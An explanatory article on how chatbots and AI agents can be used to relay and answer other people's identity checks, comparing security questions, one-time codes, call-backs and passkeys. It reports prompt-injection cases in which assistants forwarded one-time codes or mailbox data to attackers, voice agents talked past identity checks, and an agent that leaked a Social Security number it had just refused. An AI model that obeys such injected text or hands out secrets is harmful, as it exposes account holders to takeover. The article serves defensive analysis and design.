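# How language models get used to answer other people's identity checks, and how they can notice

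## Identity checks, relay attacks and the model's part in them

An identity check requires a person to show who they are before getting access, money or trust. Banks, email providers, tax preparers and worried relatives all use them. Many checks test knowledge, so anyone who can name the right school, former address or shared memory passes. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions for anyone who asks, and many can search the web. Someone facing another person's identity check can therefore give the question to a model and enter its answer.

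Suppose an attacker wants to get into the email account of a woman called Nora Field. He opens the provider's account-recovery page, enters her address and claims to have forgotten the password. The page asks which primary school she attended. He doesn't know, so in another window he gives a chatbot her name and town and asks where she went to primary school. The chatbot searches, finds a reunion notice with her name under a class photograph, and gives him the school. He copies it into the recovery page, which lets him choose a new password.

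The recovery page is the verifier, meaning the person or system that runs the check. Nora is the subject, the person whose identity is at issue. The answer is about her, but she takes no part and notices nothing. The attacker is the model's user, which means only that he is the person typing; on another day, the user might be Nora herself. The question goes from the verifier to the attacker to the model, and the answer returns by the same route, so the verifier receives only a correct answer.

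Security researchers call this arrangement a relay attack. The attacker passes a verifier's challenge to another party and returns that party's answer as his own.

### The classic relay attack

The idea goes back to a puzzle the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. A little girl plays two chess grandmasters by post, taking white against one and black against the other, and sends each one's moves to the other. In the version given in *Complexity of distance fraud attacks in graph-based distance bounding* (2014), the grandmasters are Fischer and Spassky, and she wins one game or draws both, though she may know nothing about chess.

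Smart cards turned the puzzle into a practical problem. An office door sends a fresh challenge to an employee's card, and the card computes a reply from a secret key it stores. One attacker stands at the door with a device that imitates a card, while an accomplice stands near the employee with a device that imitates a door. The two devices relay the challenge to the real card and its reply back to the door, which opens. The attackers never learn the key or break the cryptography. According to Drimer and Murdoch in *Keep Your Enemies Close*, the attackers' only constraint is that the signals must arrive in time. An earlier demonstration on door cards had shown that the time limit was generous.

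Drimer and Murdoch built a version for British bank cards and tested it on live systems. In their example, a diner puts her card into a doctored restaurant terminal to pay $20. The terminal is secretly connected to a counterfeit card held by an accomplice in a jeweller's shop, and her card is used to authorize the purchase of a $2,000 diamond.

Relay attacks are closely related to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker typically slips into an exchange that two other parties have begun and reads or changes what they send. In a classic relay, the attacker opens both conversations himself and need not read either. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) notes that the literature uses "relay attack" and "mafia fraud" interchangeably, although some authors keep "relay attack" for cases where the attacker cannot modify the messages. The broader sense, which allows changes, fits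 chatbots better because the attacker nearly always has to reword the challenge. For example, "your primary school" must at least become "Nora Field's primary school".

In a replay attack, the attacker records a valid answer and presents it again later. A verifier can defeat this by asking for something new each time, but that doesn't stop a relay, in which the genuine holder answers the new challenge too. One-time codes, which a verifier sends to the subject's phone or mailbox for a single check, have this weakness. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for government logins, class such codes as resistant to replay but warn that an impostor site can still relay a code to the real one. Nora's school is protected against neither attack. The answer it asks for never changes, so once the chatbot has supplied it, the attacker can reuse it with every verifier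 that asks for it.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The chatbot case has the same basic structure as the classic attack. The attacker passes the verifier's challenge to someone else, who supplies the answer, so the attacker can know as little about Nora as the girl knows about chess.

The relay at the office door gets its answer from the one object that holds the secret, whereas the chatbot never contacts Nora and reconstructs the answer from traces that she and other people have left in public. Investigators call gathering information about a target from publicly available sources open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Reconstruction can go wrong in ways that forwarding cannot. The reunion notice may be about another Nora Field, or our Nora may have changed schools at seven. If she deliberately gave the provider a false school, research into her childhood won't reveal it.

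The attacker could look for the school himself, and for one valuable victim he probably would. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that models matter here because of cost. They express the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Tailoring attacks to individual victims has been too expensive to do at scale, and they expect models to make it cheap. Their list of feasible attacks includes guessing passwords and the answers to security questions, with a model gathering facts about the victim from places such as social media. They did not test this attack because they saw no easy way to do so both realistically and ethically. No published study appears to have followed a challenge from a verifier's page through a model to a passed check, so the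 claim that the whole chain works at scale is still an inference from evidence about its parts.

Another difference favours the defender. *Applying recent secure element relay attack scenarios to the real world* (2012), which concerns Google's payment app, points out that the devices in a card relay need not "understand" the communication they carry. A language model has to process the meaning of a question to answer it. Its designers can therefore make it respond to what the challenge asks for and to whatever the user has revealed about the challenge's origin, which the maker of a radio repeater cannot do.

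The verifier, on the other hand, can't use distance bounding, the best-known defence against card relays. In distance bounding, the verifier times the reply and rejects it if it took too long to have come from close by. A web form has to allow people time to remember a school, so it can't set such a short deadline, and a chatbot may well answer faster than Nora would.

### When the model can reach the secret itself

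*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system powered by a language model that can plan and act over many iterations to reach a goal. An agent takes several steps on its own, using tools such as web search, a browser or a mailbox. With only web search, it still has to reconstruct the answer to an identity check. If it can also access the subject's own mail, files or stored memory, it may be able to fetch the secret and forward it, which again resembles the attack at the office door.

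The closest demonstration comes from the browser maker Brave. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a 2025 test of Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in AI assistant. The user asked the assistant to summarise a web page on which an attacker had hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). The assistant followed them, reading a one-time code from the user's logged-in mailbox and passing it to the attacker, who could then take over the user's Perplexity account. In this case, the identity being checked was the user's own, and the attacker never spoke to the model directly.

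Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to examine Comet before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal, and found the agents more vulnerable in mail, chat and calendar settings than in financial ones. In one case, a forged email thread implied that the user had approved a request, and the agent retrieved confidential data and sent it to the attacker.

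An agent can also give up a secret that it has just refused to reveal. Shapira and colleagues let twenty researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks. One agent refused a stranger's direct request for a Social Security number, but when he asked for the email containing it, the agent forwarded the whole thing. The refusal depended on how he phrased the request. Mailboxes hold many such secrets. Carlini and colleagues used a language model to find more than 600 passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool found, and with fewer false alarms.

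Designers need different controls for the two routes. Reconstruction uses material that anyone might find, so the hard part is judging why the user wants it. Forwarding relies on access that the subject granted for another purpose, so the first question is whether the information should leave the mailbox at all.

### What each type of check requires of a model

A security question asks about the subject's life, and the verifier either stored the answer in advance or draws it from records. Nora's provider used stored answers. To answer this kind of question, a model needs a public trace of the fact, and its answer has to match what the subject typed at sign-up, perhaps many years ago. Verifiers may come to accept looser matches. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes a login system in which a model writes questions from a profile of the account holder and grades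 the replies by meaning, so that a paraphrase passes. This would help a forgetful subject, but also an attacker whose reconstructed answer is only roughly right. To compensate, the system asks more questions. It can also ask about recent account activity, which public sources would rarely reveal.

Questions drawn from records don't require the subject to enrol. The verifier buys them from a data company and might ask which of several streets the subject once lived on. Thomson Reuters' *Knowledge-based authentication (KBA) question generation* describes a product that asks taxpayers such questions before they can open sensitive documents. The questions come from the data broker LexisNexis, which draws on public records and credit agencies. To answer them, a model would need the same records or a site that republishes them. It can often find old addresses through a web search, but it normally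 can't find the details of a loan unless it is working as an agent that can open the subject's own files. Thomson Reuters calls the practice standard among banks and says that the US tax authority requires it in certain cases, even though NIST bars knowledge-based checks from identity verification.

A personal challenge question is one that somebody who knows the subject makes up on the spot to test whether a caller or writer is really that person. For example, a mother who gets a message from an unfamiliar number, supposedly from her son and asking for money, may ask what went wrong on the last family holiday. No database holds the answer. A model would need a post or photograph that happens to record the event, access to the family's messages, or a memory of earlier conversations in which the son described it. Without these, it can offer a plausible guess, and how well that works depends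 on how much the question reveals. The attacker also has little time to answer, especially on a live call.

A model can't reconstruct a one-time code from what it knows about the subject. NIST requires codes sent to a separate device to have at least six random digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. A single guess at six digits has one chance in a million of being right, so the model must be able to read the phone or mailbox where the code arrives. NIST doesn't allow email for ordinary login codes but makes an exception for account-recovery codes, so an agent with access to a mailbox may still come across codes that open an account.

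### Why the model is unwitting

The chatbot in Nora's case received a question about a school, without the recovery page, the provider's name or the fact that a correct answer would unlock an account. The same words could have come from a former classmate, a local historian, a cousin filling in a family tree, or Nora herself, if she had forgotten which of two schools she attended first. The model's part is "unwitting" in the sense that it receives the question without the check that produced it. The information may be quite ordinary. A school's name does no harm in a reunion notice but a great deal on a recovery page. The theory of contextual integrity, which ties privacy to the norms of the setting information came from, is meant to capture this difference.

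The gap can narrow within a single conversation. A user may paste in the whole recovery page, mention that he is locked out, or ask for the answer in the exact format of a form. Agents often have more evidence than chatbots do, because a message containing a one-time code usually includes the code's purpose. The assistant in Brave's demonstration had such a message in its context and passed the code on anyway.

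Research on card relay attacks classifies them by who knows about the fraud. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) defines mafia fraud as a relay in which the genuine card and the reader are both unaware of the intruder between them. In terrorist fraud, the card collaborates with the intruder. A chatbot that tells a stranger the name of Nora's school, when the conversation contains nothing else, is like the unaware card. If the stranger has said he is trying to get into her account, a chatbot that still answers is much closer to the collaborating card.

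## Which checks a looked-up answer can pass, and what can replace them

Security questions like the one on Nora's recovery page were weak long before anyone could ask a chatbot for the answers. Researchers measured how often strangers and acquaintances could guess the answers, and how often the account's owner could remember them. A lookup makes an attacker better at answering without changing how well the owner remembers.

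### How often people could guess the answers

The largest study, *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015), analysed hundreds of millions of answers stored by Google to see how often an attacker who knows nothing about the subject would succeed by trying the most common answers first. A single guess, "pizza", would have matched 19.7% of English speakers' answers to "What is your favorite food?". Ten guesses would have found the city of birth of 39% of Korean speakers and the father's middle name of 21% of Spanish speakers (Bursztein and Caron, *New Research*, 2015).

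An attacker first has to learn which answers are common, which costs little. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* reports that paying 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing site to answer two of the questions took less than a day, cost $100 and produced a list that worked very well for guessing. For questions about names, the researchers used 100 million names from public Facebook listings.

Even a question whose true answer is unique to each person can be open to guessing. A single guess would have matched 4.2% of English speakers' answers to a question about their frequent-flyer number, because many people had typed something false. Of the users who admitted to giving fake answers, 37% told Bonneau and colleagues that they wanted to make them harder to guess, but they tended to invent the same things, which made the answers easier to guess. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions*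 (2015) also found untruthful answers among 3.9 million leaked from a dating site. Nora could have invented a school too, but people recall made-up answers less well than true ones.

Even so, 40% of English-speaking account owners in the US couldn't produce their answer when they needed it, according to Google's records of about 11 million recovery claims from 2013. The answers that were hardest to guess were also the hardest to remember. Among these users, 55% recalled their first phone number, but only 22% recalled their library card number and 9% their frequent-flyer number. Owners' answers also change over time. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* gives the success rate for favourite food as 74% after a month and 47% after a year.

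An attacker who knows the subject can also guess some answers. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used for resetting webmail passwords. Participants answered the questions, and their acquaintances then tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of them. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. The study was small, with 130 people according to a press report quoted in *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?*. Many participants also lived in the same area, which helps to explain why five tries at the most popular answers succeeded 13% of the time.

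Neither study measured an attacker who researches a particular stranger, but there is a famous case. In 2008 someone took over the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for US vice-president, by answering her security questions, which included her date of birth and where she had met her husband. According to CIO's *Study*, a magazine report on the work of Schechter and colleagues, the student accused of the takeover said he had needed less than an hour of online research. An attacker could look up the answers without knowing Palin or guessing, and a chatbot with web search can now do this for its user.

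### What changes when the attacker can look the answer up

Verifiers have traditionally strengthened security questions by asking more than one. Bursztein and Caron worked out the effect for the two easiest questions in Google's data, city of birth and father's middle name. With ten guesses, an attacker would get the first right 6.9% of the time and the second 14.6% of the time, but both only 1% of the time. However, account owners would recall both answers only 59% of the time, so requiring both would lock many of them out.

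The same measure works badly against lookup, as an example shows. Suppose a stranger has a 20% chance of guessing each answer, close to the figure for favourite food. An attacker with a search tool finds each answer 90% of the time, a number chosen for illustration, since real success depends on the person and the fact. The owner recalls each answer 61% of the time, the rate that *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* gives for English-language questions in the US. If success on each question is independent of the others, the chance of passing the whole check is the single-question rate raised to the power of the number of questions.

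| Who answers | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger guessing common answers | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Attacker looking answers up | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Owner relying on memory | 61% | 37% | 23% |

The attacker who looks up answers passes more than twice as often as the owner when there are two questions, and more than three times as often when there are three. Each extra question multiplies his advantage by 90/61, so a verifier that responds to fraud by asking more questions mostly shuts out its own customers.

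Treating the two answers as independent is a simplification. Someone with a well-documented life probably has both answers online, and an owner who has forgotten one may well have forgotten the other. But however the answers are related, an attacker who can find each one 90% of the time will find both at least 80% of the time, while an owner who remembers each one 61% of the time will remember both at most 61% of the time. The attacker therefore still passes more often than the owner. This result depends much more on the attacker's 90% rate than on independence. If he could find each answer only half the time, he would pass two independent questions 25% of the time, less often than the owner.

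The fixes that Schechter and colleagues proposed were also aimed at guessers. They suggested dropping any question whose five most popular answers succeed more than 10% of the time, and penalising wrong answers more heavily when they are popular. A limit on attempts has the same purpose. None of these would stop the man who has found Nora's reunion notice, because he enters an unusual answer and gets it right the first time.

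### Why a cheap lookup matters more than a good one

Palin was a valuable enough target to justify an hour of an attacker's work, but most people are not. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a choice between depth and breadth. An attacker can put a lot of effort into one valuable target or run the same simple attack against millions of people, but has almost never been able to do both. They argue that language models remove this choice because a model can tailor the attack to each person.

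Existing tools can already turn facts about a person into a list of likely passwords, and a language model could now supply those facts. Attackers could also train a model to predict which password a person with a given name, age and set of hobbies is likely to choose.

A rough calculation with invented prices shows how much a model could lower an attacker's costs. If an hour of research costs him $20 and the answers he finds pass the check 81% of the time, he breaks even on accounts worth about $25. If a model does the same research for 50 cents, he breaks even at about 62 cents. The attack can still be profitable if the model is less accurate than the human researcher. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack which fails 10% of the time because the model made something up loses only 10% of its value, so errors that would rule a model out for careful work hardly matter to a thief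 with many targets.

Carlini and colleagues did not test the attack, so this remains an argument about costs, with no measured pass rate or price. A correct answer also may not be enough to get into an account. Google says it treated security questions as a last resort for years and never accepted them as the only proof of ownership. An attacker there would also have to seem legitimate in other ways, for instance by connecting from a plausible place.

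### Memories that resist lookup

Personal challenge questions can do better. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes the best-known example. A Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number was unfamiliar. In the phone call that followed, the voice convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly.

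Several features of the question made it hard to answer with a model's help. The recommendation was only days old, so it had had little time to reach a public page. As far as anyone has reported, only two people knew of it. It could have been almost any book (it was Alberto Felice De Toni's *Decalogue of Complexity*), so a lucky guess was unlikely. The executive chose the question during the call, so the impostor could not prepare and had at most a few seconds to find an answer.

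Lepido does not report whether Vigna recommended the book aloud or in a message. If he did it by email, an agent with access to either man's mailbox could probably have found the title quickly enough to avoid an awkward pause. If Vigna had praised the book in a public post, an ordinary search tool might have found it too. Even a spoken recommendation may leave a record if an automatic notetaker was running in the meeting, or if one of the men later mentioned the book to an assistant that remembers past conversations. The person asking can't always know whether such a record exists. It is safer to ask about something that happened face to face and that neither person had any reason to write down, though the genuine person then has to remember it too.

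The Ferrari call shows that a good question can end a fraud, but it is a single incident known from anonymous sources, and the executive was already suspicious before he asked the question. Nobody appears to have measured how often such questions work or how often genuine callers fail them.

### What the US standard forbids and still allows

Organisations that want to replace security questions often look to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*. NIST (2025) finalised the current revision in July 2025. Organisations outside the US government can adopt the guidelines voluntarily.

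NIST's ban on knowledge-based checks applies to identity proofing, the first check on who a person is. For later logins, which the guidelines treat separately, NIST recognises and sets requirements for passwords, lists of random codes issued in advance, messages to a separate device, one-time-password generators and cryptographic keys, but not security questions.

The checks still allowed depend on how much assurance a service needs. The lowest of three levels requires only one factor, which can be a password. The middle level requires two distinct factors. The service must also offer a phishing-resistant option, meaning one that an impostor website can't capture and pass on, but users may choose something weaker, so one-time codes by text message are still allowed. The highest level requires a phishing-resistant method based on a cryptographic key that nobody can export from the device.

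NIST still allows recovery codes by email, but it makes subscribers responsible for not sharing their secrets and accepts that technical controls can rarely detect deliberate sharing. Someone who connects an assistant to their mailbox probably doesn't think of that as sharing codes.

### Comparing the replacements

A designer worried about relay through a model can usefully compare checks by whether the model could supply what the verifier asks for. The table separates a chatbot with web search from an agent that can read the subject's messages, because several checks stop only the chatbot.

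| Check | Could a chatbot with web search supply the answer? | Could an agent with the subject's messages supply it? | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security question | Often, if the fact is public | Often | The answer never changes |
| Personal challenge question | Rarely, if the memory is recent and private | Yes, if someone wrote it down | The genuine person may forget |
| Agreed family word | Only if it is easy to guess | Yes, if someone wrote it down | Anyone who hears it can reuse it |
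| One-time code | No | Yes, if it arrives where the agent can read it | The subject may hand it to an impostor |
| Call-back on a known number | No, there is nothing to answer | No, unless it can take the call | An attacker may control the line |
| Passkey | No, there is nothing to type | No, messages don't contain the key | Account recovery may bypass it |

A family word is a secret that relatives agree on in advance for emergencies. Nora could arrange with her mother that any urgent request for money must include the word "gasworks". Nothing public connects the word to Nora, so a model with web search has nothing to work it out from. The protection disappears if the family agrees on the word in a group chat, or picks the dog's name. As with any fixed secret, an impostor who hears the word from Nora's mother can use it on the rest of the family. It works best when the family agrees on it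 in person and the person asking for money has to say it first.

In a call-back, the person who receives a request hangs up and dials a number he already had. The Ferrari executive could have rung Vigna's usual mobile. This tests who answers a particular phone, so no fact about Vigna would help the impostor. An attacker can still defeat it by taking over the line, for example by persuading the phone company to move the number to his own SIM card. The number also has to come from an old contact list or a bank card, because one in the suspicious message may well belong to the attacker, and one that a chatbot finds on the web could have come from a page he planted.

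One-time codes protect against reconstruction and are easier for owners than security questions. In Google's data, 81% of recovery attempts by text message and 75% by email succeeded, compared with 61% for English-language questions in the US. The remaining problem is that a person deceived by an impostor, or an agent that reads the mailbox, can forward the code.

Passkeys deal with most of this. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on the subject's phone or computer. At login the website sends a fresh challenge, the subject unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. The device signs only for the website the key belongs to, so an impostor site can't relay the challenge as the fake restaurant terminal did with the diner's bank card. The subject never sees an answer that he could type into a chat window. NIST now also accepts passkeys that synchronise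 between a person's devices. Synchronising helps someone who loses a phone, but it makes the account that synchronises the passkeys worth attacking, and a key that can be copied between devices doesn't meet the rule for the highest level.

A passkey protects only the login. An agent in a browser where the subject has already logged in doesn't need to pass the check again, which is why the assistant in Brave's demonstration could read the mailbox. Many services also let people who have lost their passkey recover the account another way. If that way is a question about a primary school, an attacker can claim to have lost the passkey and look up the answer.

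### Checks that models write or run

Some verifiers are instead giving models part of the checking to do. In the January 2026 proposal *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, a model writes questions from a subject's profile and grades the replies by meaning. Chan and Chan tested the grading with the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 1,000 questions and stored answers. They altered the correct answers by adding or removing inessential words, and wrote incorrect ones for comparison. The system, which combines the model's grade with a numerical measure of how similar the reply is to the stored answer, accepted 99.5% of the reworded correct answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones.

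The 0.1% measures how often the system accepts a wrong answer. An attacker who has looked up the answer gives a right one, which the system is designed to accept. The sample questions include the subject's primary school and mother's maiden name, so some are as exposed as Nora's. Others ask which cinema the subject last visited or which underground station he last left. A search of the public web wouldn't find those answers, but an agent that can read his ticket receipts might. The extra questions meant to offset lenient grading help against someone who is guessing but, as the pass-rate example shows, help much less against someone who can find the answers.

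When Chan and Chan gave ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 a document and asked for twenty questions, both models drew too many from the beginning and the end. An attacker who knew this could focus on those parts. The researchers' remedy is to split the document into sections and ask for the same number of questions from each.

A caller can also persuade the model running the check to let them through. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built simulated voice agents for a bank's call centre, an IT help desk and a logistics firm, using seven models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The bank's agent asked callers for a phone number and a stored answer such as a pet's name or city of birth. A second model played the attacker, with personas such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly person, and had up to ten turns per conversation to get through.

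When the agent could read customer records directly, attackers bypassed the identity check in between 9.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 18.0% (Qwen2 Audio) of attempts. When it could only send queries to the database, without seeing the underlying records, the rate fell to zero for all seven models, probably because an agent that never sees the stored answer can't reveal it or decide that a close answer is good enough. In the direct-access setting, where Li and colleagues compared the two, human attackers were better at bypassing the check than the automated attacker. All seven models are well behind current ones.

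The figure of zero is encouraging, but it covers only attempts to persuade the agent. The simulated customers existed only in the researchers' database, so an attacker had no reunion notices or old posts to search. A caller who already knew the right pet's name would have passed the check in either design. Limiting what the agent can see protects the bank's stored answer, but doesn't stop an attacker from finding the same answer in something the customer has shared elsewhere.

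The largest known failure of a check involving a model happened at Meta in 2026. In March, the company announced AI support that could reset passwords for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. By the end of May, attackers had briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the hackers claimed to show their method. In the video, the attacker connected through a server near the target's home town, asked for a password reset and told the support assistant to link the account to a new email address that belonged to the attacker. The assistant then sent a one-time code to that address.

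Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives a somewhat different account. It says the support tool itself worked as intended, but a bug in separate code meant that the system didn't check whether the email address matched the one on the account, so it sent password-reset links to strangers. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225 and date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. Meta's letter to Nebraska describes its count as an upper bound, because the genuine owners may have requested some of the resets.

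On either account, Meta's system was itself the verifier, whereas the chatbot in Nora's case was asked for a fact about the subject, and its answer was passed to another verifier. Meta's system failed to verify the attackers and sent the means of entry to an address they had chosen, so they never had to answer a security question or intercept a code. A one-time code proves only that someone can read the mailbox it goes to, so the verifier also has to check that it is the right mailbox.

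Meta says that the attackers could log in after a reset only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, and Krebs on Security concludes that even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped them. Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to make the system start a reset only after comparing the email address with the account's existing details. Designers can put that comparison in ordinary code, where nothing a user tells the assistant can change the result.

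## What models and search agents can find out about a person

The chatbot in Nora's case found her school by searching the web. A model may also recall such a fact if its training text contained it, or infer it from clues. For example, if Nora's old posts mention the village where she grew up and her walk to school, a model could conclude that she went to the village's only primary school.

Agents often combine these routes, but each depends on different material and fails differently. Researchers have studied only some of the facts used in security questions, so the matches in this table are partly based on judgement.

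| Route | What it depends on | Security questions most exposed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Training text about the person | A famous person's birthplace, date of birth or mother's name | A plausible guess based on the name |
| Lookup | A page that states the fact | Schools, past employers, former addresses, relatives' names | A fact about a namesake |
| Inference | Clues in one or more sources, often the person's own posts | Birthplace, home town, first pet, favourite places | A wrong conclusion from true clues |

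### Recall from training

Large models can recall a lot about famous people. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested eight models without web search on 100 well-known people and 100 invented names. They gave each model short statements about a person, such as where he lives, cut off after the first two letters of a possible answer, and asked it to complete the last word. If the model kept giving the same answer across different wordings and starting letters, they took this as a sign that it associated the answer with the name.

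At least 83% of the dates of birth that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave for the famous people were correct. For mothers' names, 71% of Grok-3's answers were correct, compared with 2% for Ministral 8B, a small open model. An attacker targeting someone as well known as Sarah Palin may therefore get some answers from a large model without any search.

Models can recall much less about ordinary people. Staufer and Morehouse also had 303 residents of the European Union enter their own names, choose three facts each and judge GPT-4o's answers. The model's top guess was right 45% of the time, but it did best on sex, sexual orientation and native language, which few verifiers ask about. It gave the right place of birth for 15 of the 39 people who chose that fact, the right date of birth for 2 of 44, the right mother's name for 1 of 10 and the right father's name for none of 8. It named a place where the person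 had studied in 6 of 10 cases, but ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Even these results overstate what an attacker could find out. The participants had typed in the true answers, and the tool included the first two letters of each among its prompts, mixed with random pairs of letters. An attacker wouldn't have those letters. Many of the correct answers may also have come from the name alone. Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among the others. A model that gives a Portuguese birthplace for a Portuguese name is guessing, much like a stranger who tries the most common answers first.

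Newer models may recall more. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. They used a model to write a fictional interview with each person based on those pages, removed the direct identifiers, and asked other models to name the interviewee. Without search, three recent open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) named between 15% and 28% of the people. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 2.8%.

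These people had public profiles, and an interview contains many more clues than a recovery page, so the percentages don't apply to someone like Nora. But they show that switching off web search doesn't remove the risk for people with a public presence. A model's recall can also guide its search. In 22% of the interviews, Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models, searched for the right person's name before any result had shown it, and then identified them correctly. It was using the web to check a name it had already come up with.

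### What an agent can find from a name and an affiliation

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurement of lookup. It sorts personal information into three tiers by how much work it takes to obtain. Direct identifiable information, such as an email address, is stated on a page. Contextually inferred information is implied by a single source. An agent can obtain aggregated mosaic information only by combining several sources. The first tier corresponds to lookup and the other two to inference. In a survey, 60 people rated a stranger's use of information as more invasive the further the information went beyond what a page stated.

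Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer to measure how much a stranger could discover about a person. It starts with the person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university, and works in up to five rounds. In each round, the model writes search queries based on what it has found so far. It discards results that look irrelevant or repetitive, reads the rest and checks whether they are about the right person. It then updates the person's profile by adding new facts, revising old ones and deleting any that the new evidence contradicts. Finally, it looks for patterns across the profile and for gaps to fill in the next round. A second model examines photographs, including any text visible in the background.

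The researchers tried the agent on 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, who had all consented. Human checkers reviewed every fact. For comparison, three computer science doctoral students, described in the study as "human experts", did the same task by hand.

| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
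| GPT-4o with search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and extended reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about six times as many facts as the students in roughly the same time, for less than $3 per person. About seven of its 96 facts were wrong, while the students made no errors. Carlini and colleagues expected models to make this kind of information gathering cheap.

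GPT-4o got no facts right from the name and affiliation alone, but 71% of its facts were right once it could search. It took 13 seconds, which wouldn't be a problem on a recovery page but would be an awkward pause in a phone call like the one to the Ferrari executive. DeepSeek V3 also had a search tool, but only 3% of its facts were correct.

Chen and colleagues then ran the agent with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. It found an average of 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. This study gives better evidence about ordinary people than the first, because the subjects were more varied and knew the truth about themselves. It is not clear why the same model's accuracy rose from 79% to 92%, but the volunteers may have confirmed true statements that an outside checker could not have verified.

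Three quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent. All of them said they had no control over it, although the researchers helped some of them get the original pages taken down. Nora is in the same position if a former classmate posted the reunion notice.

### Inference from scattered clues

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) began the systematic study of what language models can infer about the author of a text. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, without mentioning any city. GPT-4 concluded that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre.

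Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles and tested nine models on eight attributes, including location, place of birth, age and occupation. The models were up to 85% accurate with their first guess and 95% within three guesses. The three-guess figure matters when a verifier allows several attempts. The researchers reported that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that human readers did. Removing names and places with standard anonymisation tools didn't prevent the inferences, because local slang and other small clues remained.

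The 85% measures agreement with labels the researchers assigned after reading the profiles, so it doesn't show how often the Reddit users would have agreed. Only 50 of the 1,184 labels were places of birth, the attribute closest to a common security question.

An agent that can search can also collect the clues itself. For one volunteer, the agent built by Chen and colleagues followed a link from a personal homepage to a social media account. The posts showed cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city, regular weekends in another, and meals at expensive restaurants in both. None of the posts revealed much individually, but from them the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and an approximate income. The volunteer confirmed all of this. The location of a family home could help an attacker answer questions about a home town or a former address.

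*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) supports the same conclusion for social media. It tested a group of cooperating agents on the public accounts of real participants. The agents scored 97.3% at extracting stated facts, on a measure that penalises both errors and omissions. The attributes they inferred scored an average of 4.73 out of 5.

People may also write more freely under a pseudonym. Nora might never mention her first cat under her own name but talk about it often on a pet forum. To use those posts, an attacker has to connect the forum account to her, which is called deanonymization.

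Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well agents can identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts and removed anything that directly identified them. An agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on 86. It therefore identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

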